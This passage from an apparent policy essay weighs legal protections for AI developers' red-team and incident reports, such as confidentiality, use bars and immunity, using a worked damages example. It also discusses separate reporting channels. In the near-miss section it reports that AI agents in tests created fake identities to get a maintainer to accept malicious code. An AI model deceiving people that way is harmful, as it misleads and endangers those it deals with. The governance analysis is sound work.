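| No protection | The failure rate, probably in cautious wording | That the developer knew of the failures, from its own report | $5 million |
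| Confidentiality rule | The failure rate, and details that would help an attacker | The same, once they have sued | $4 million to $5 million |
| Use bar on the report only | The failure rate, and perhaps the developer's doubts about the fix | That the developer knew of the failures, from the test log | $5 million, if the log angers the jury as much as the report would |
| Use bar on the report and the test log | The same | Only what emails and testimony show | Nothing; it loses up to $4 million |
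| Immunity for filing a report | Whatever the law requires the report to contain | As much as with no protection, but they recover nothing unless the developer was reckless | $3 million |

With no protection, the families can use the report to show that the developer knew about the failures and released the model anyway. They must still prove that the model's help made the attack possible, probably from the developer's logs of the criminal's conversations. The developer couldn't normally prevent this use of the report by having a lawyer sit in on the test. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that courts do not treat routine testing as privileged merely because a lawyer took part.

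A confidentiality rule would let the developer tell the regulator exactly how its staff got past the safeguard without teaching anyone else to do it. The families could obtain the report in discovery, but they might never learn that an AI model was involved. If secrecy halved the chance of a lawsuit whether or not the developer had tested, the developer would save $4 million by not testing, instead of $5 million.

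The effect of a use bar depends on whether it covers the test log. If the families can use the log, the jury will learn about the same four failures, and testing may be as risky for the developer as it is with no protection. The bar would then protect only the developer's comments on the results, which might still make the report franker. If the bar also covers the log, and no other evidence of the failures reaches the jury, testing costs the developer $6 million on average, compared with $10 million for not testing. But the families may then be unable to show that the developer knew anything. When a company holds the only record, a use bar encourages testing only to the extent that it keeps the results from the jury.

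Under an immunity that covered the attack, a developer that found the four failures and ignored them might count as reckless, so a developer that tests must also pay to fix any flaw it finds. Testing would cost it $3 million on average, and not testing would cost it nothing. If the immunity instead required the developer to pass a test chosen by an outside body, refusing the test would cost it $10 million in damages, so it would save $7 million by taking the test. This rule encourages testing more than any of the others, but it leaves the families without compensation.

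A legislature could instead address the jury's anger directly by letting the families use all the evidence but ruling out punitive damages for a flaw that the developer had reported and reasonably tried to fix. The families could still recover full compensation for their losses. If the whole fourfold increase came from punitive damages, testing would cost the developer $6 million, as it does under the broader use bar. But anger may also make a jury more willing to find the developer careless in the first place.

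Under strict liability, the families would need less from the report. Another model bill, summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable and let injured people sue. The families would then need evidence of what the developer knew mainly to win punitive damages, so a use bar would harm them less.

### Separate channels for learning and accountability

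Wei and Heim looked at nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and found that one reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. For example, a company will hesitate to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that can fine it.

In these industries, regulators usually run the compulsory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory power tend to run systems that don't punish anyone, as NASA does for pilots. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want reports, because a long list of incidents can make it look bad. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The FRONTIER Act would instead send incident reports to the Commerce Department, which could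 also suspend a developer's model.

A law with two channels could divide the information about the failed safeguard. The developer would have to tell the regulator that the safeguard failed in 4 of 200 attempts, and the families could use that report in court. The developer would send its analysis of why the safeguard failed, and how far it trusted the repair, to a separate body with no power over developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a form that covers the suspected contributing factors behind an incident. A company's lawyer would most want to delete early guesses of this kind. A use bar could protect this analysis without hiding the failure rate.

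The regulator would not see the most useful part of the report, so the separate body would need a duty to warn the regulator of any imminent danger, even though this would make some developers more guarded in their reports.

It's uncertain whether developers would use such a channel. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery, but this measures individual doctors' expectations rather than companies' behavior. Evidence from rail is discouraging. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a copy of NASA's aviation system and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

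Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. A close partnership between developers and the government could also lead officials to serve the industry's interests.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the government make anonymous reporting easy and give companies useful safety bulletins in return. With only five developers, anonymity would offer little protection, so they would have to rely mainly on the legal protection.

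Somebody also has to investigate serious incidents. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* suggests a safety board that could find the root causes of major AI incidents and advise the industry. Such a board would need to be established by statute. The Cyber Safety Review Board was established only by executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in the middle of an investigation.

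### Choices in designing a narrow protection

A legislature could protect reports of near misses but not reports of actual harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. In a near miss during the UK institute's tests, AI agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that this caused no harm only because the maintainer refused. A report on such an event could teach other developers a lot, and no injured person would need it as evidence.

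However, if the same model hurts somebody a month later, the near-miss report becomes the best proof that the developer had been warned. The law could reduce this problem by protecting only the developer's analysis. The logs and the report's date and subject would remain usable as evidence, so a jury could still learn about the warning. Developers would still have some fear of reporting, but a protection that hid the warning itself would weaken injured people's claims too much.

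Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to protect compulsory reports or only voluntary ones. If the law protects only voluntary reports, developers have a reason to disclose damaging information there and say little in the compulsory ones. To prevent this, the law could specify what a compulsory report must contain and deny protection to that information, wherever the developer discloses it.

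Compulsory reporting can work without special protection. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The wording of such a duty matters, because where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

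A duty to report can also be combined with protection for the person who reports. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, European aviation rules do this and require identities to be removed from reports. But those rules mainly help individual workers, who have less to lose from a lawsuit than a developer does.

Both kinds of report depend on the developer having looked for the danger, so the law needs a minimum duty to test. A fixed list of tests would soon go out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. The law could instead set a general standard and let outside evaluators choose the tests. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a court would consider whether a developer's testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The developer would have to keep its results for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them,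 the court could infer that they were unfavourable, which would give developers a reason to keep written records. The reasonableness standard would leave developers unsure until after an accident whether they had tested enough, though a regulator could reduce that uncertainty by approving test plans in advance.

Developers that lie, or that find a danger and do nothing about it, should lose the protection. But a developer can't write frankly if it fears that a court will later take the protection away, and after a disaster any repair that failed looks like inaction. The law could instead require the developer to state in its report what it will do about the danger and by when, and let it keep the protection if it does those things. For example, a developer that promised to adjust a safeguard and repeat a test would keep the protection once it had done both on time, even if the repair failed.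 If the developer promised only something trivial, the regulator could reject the plan.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar approach for outside researchers, who would be protected if they could show afterward that they had met the stated conditions. A judge could check privately whether a developer had lied or broken its promise.

Finally, the protection could expire after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. This would suit a fast-changing technology, and Arnold and Llerena expect the scope of incident reporting to change as societies learn which capabilities matter most. But a company might not write frankly if its report could become evidence once the law lapsed. Companies that shared information about cyberattacks faced similar uncertainty when their protection lapsed in 2025. A legislature could avoid this by permanently protecting anything a developer filed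 while the law was in force.

An expiry date is useful only if someone measures the protection's results before that date. The FAA kept extending its near-miss immunity in the 1960s without publishing figures that could show whether it worked. An AI law could require an outside evaluator to test a sample of models each year and compare its findings with the developers' reports. If developers were still missing or leaving out the same dangers after several years, the legislature would have good reason to let the protection lapse.
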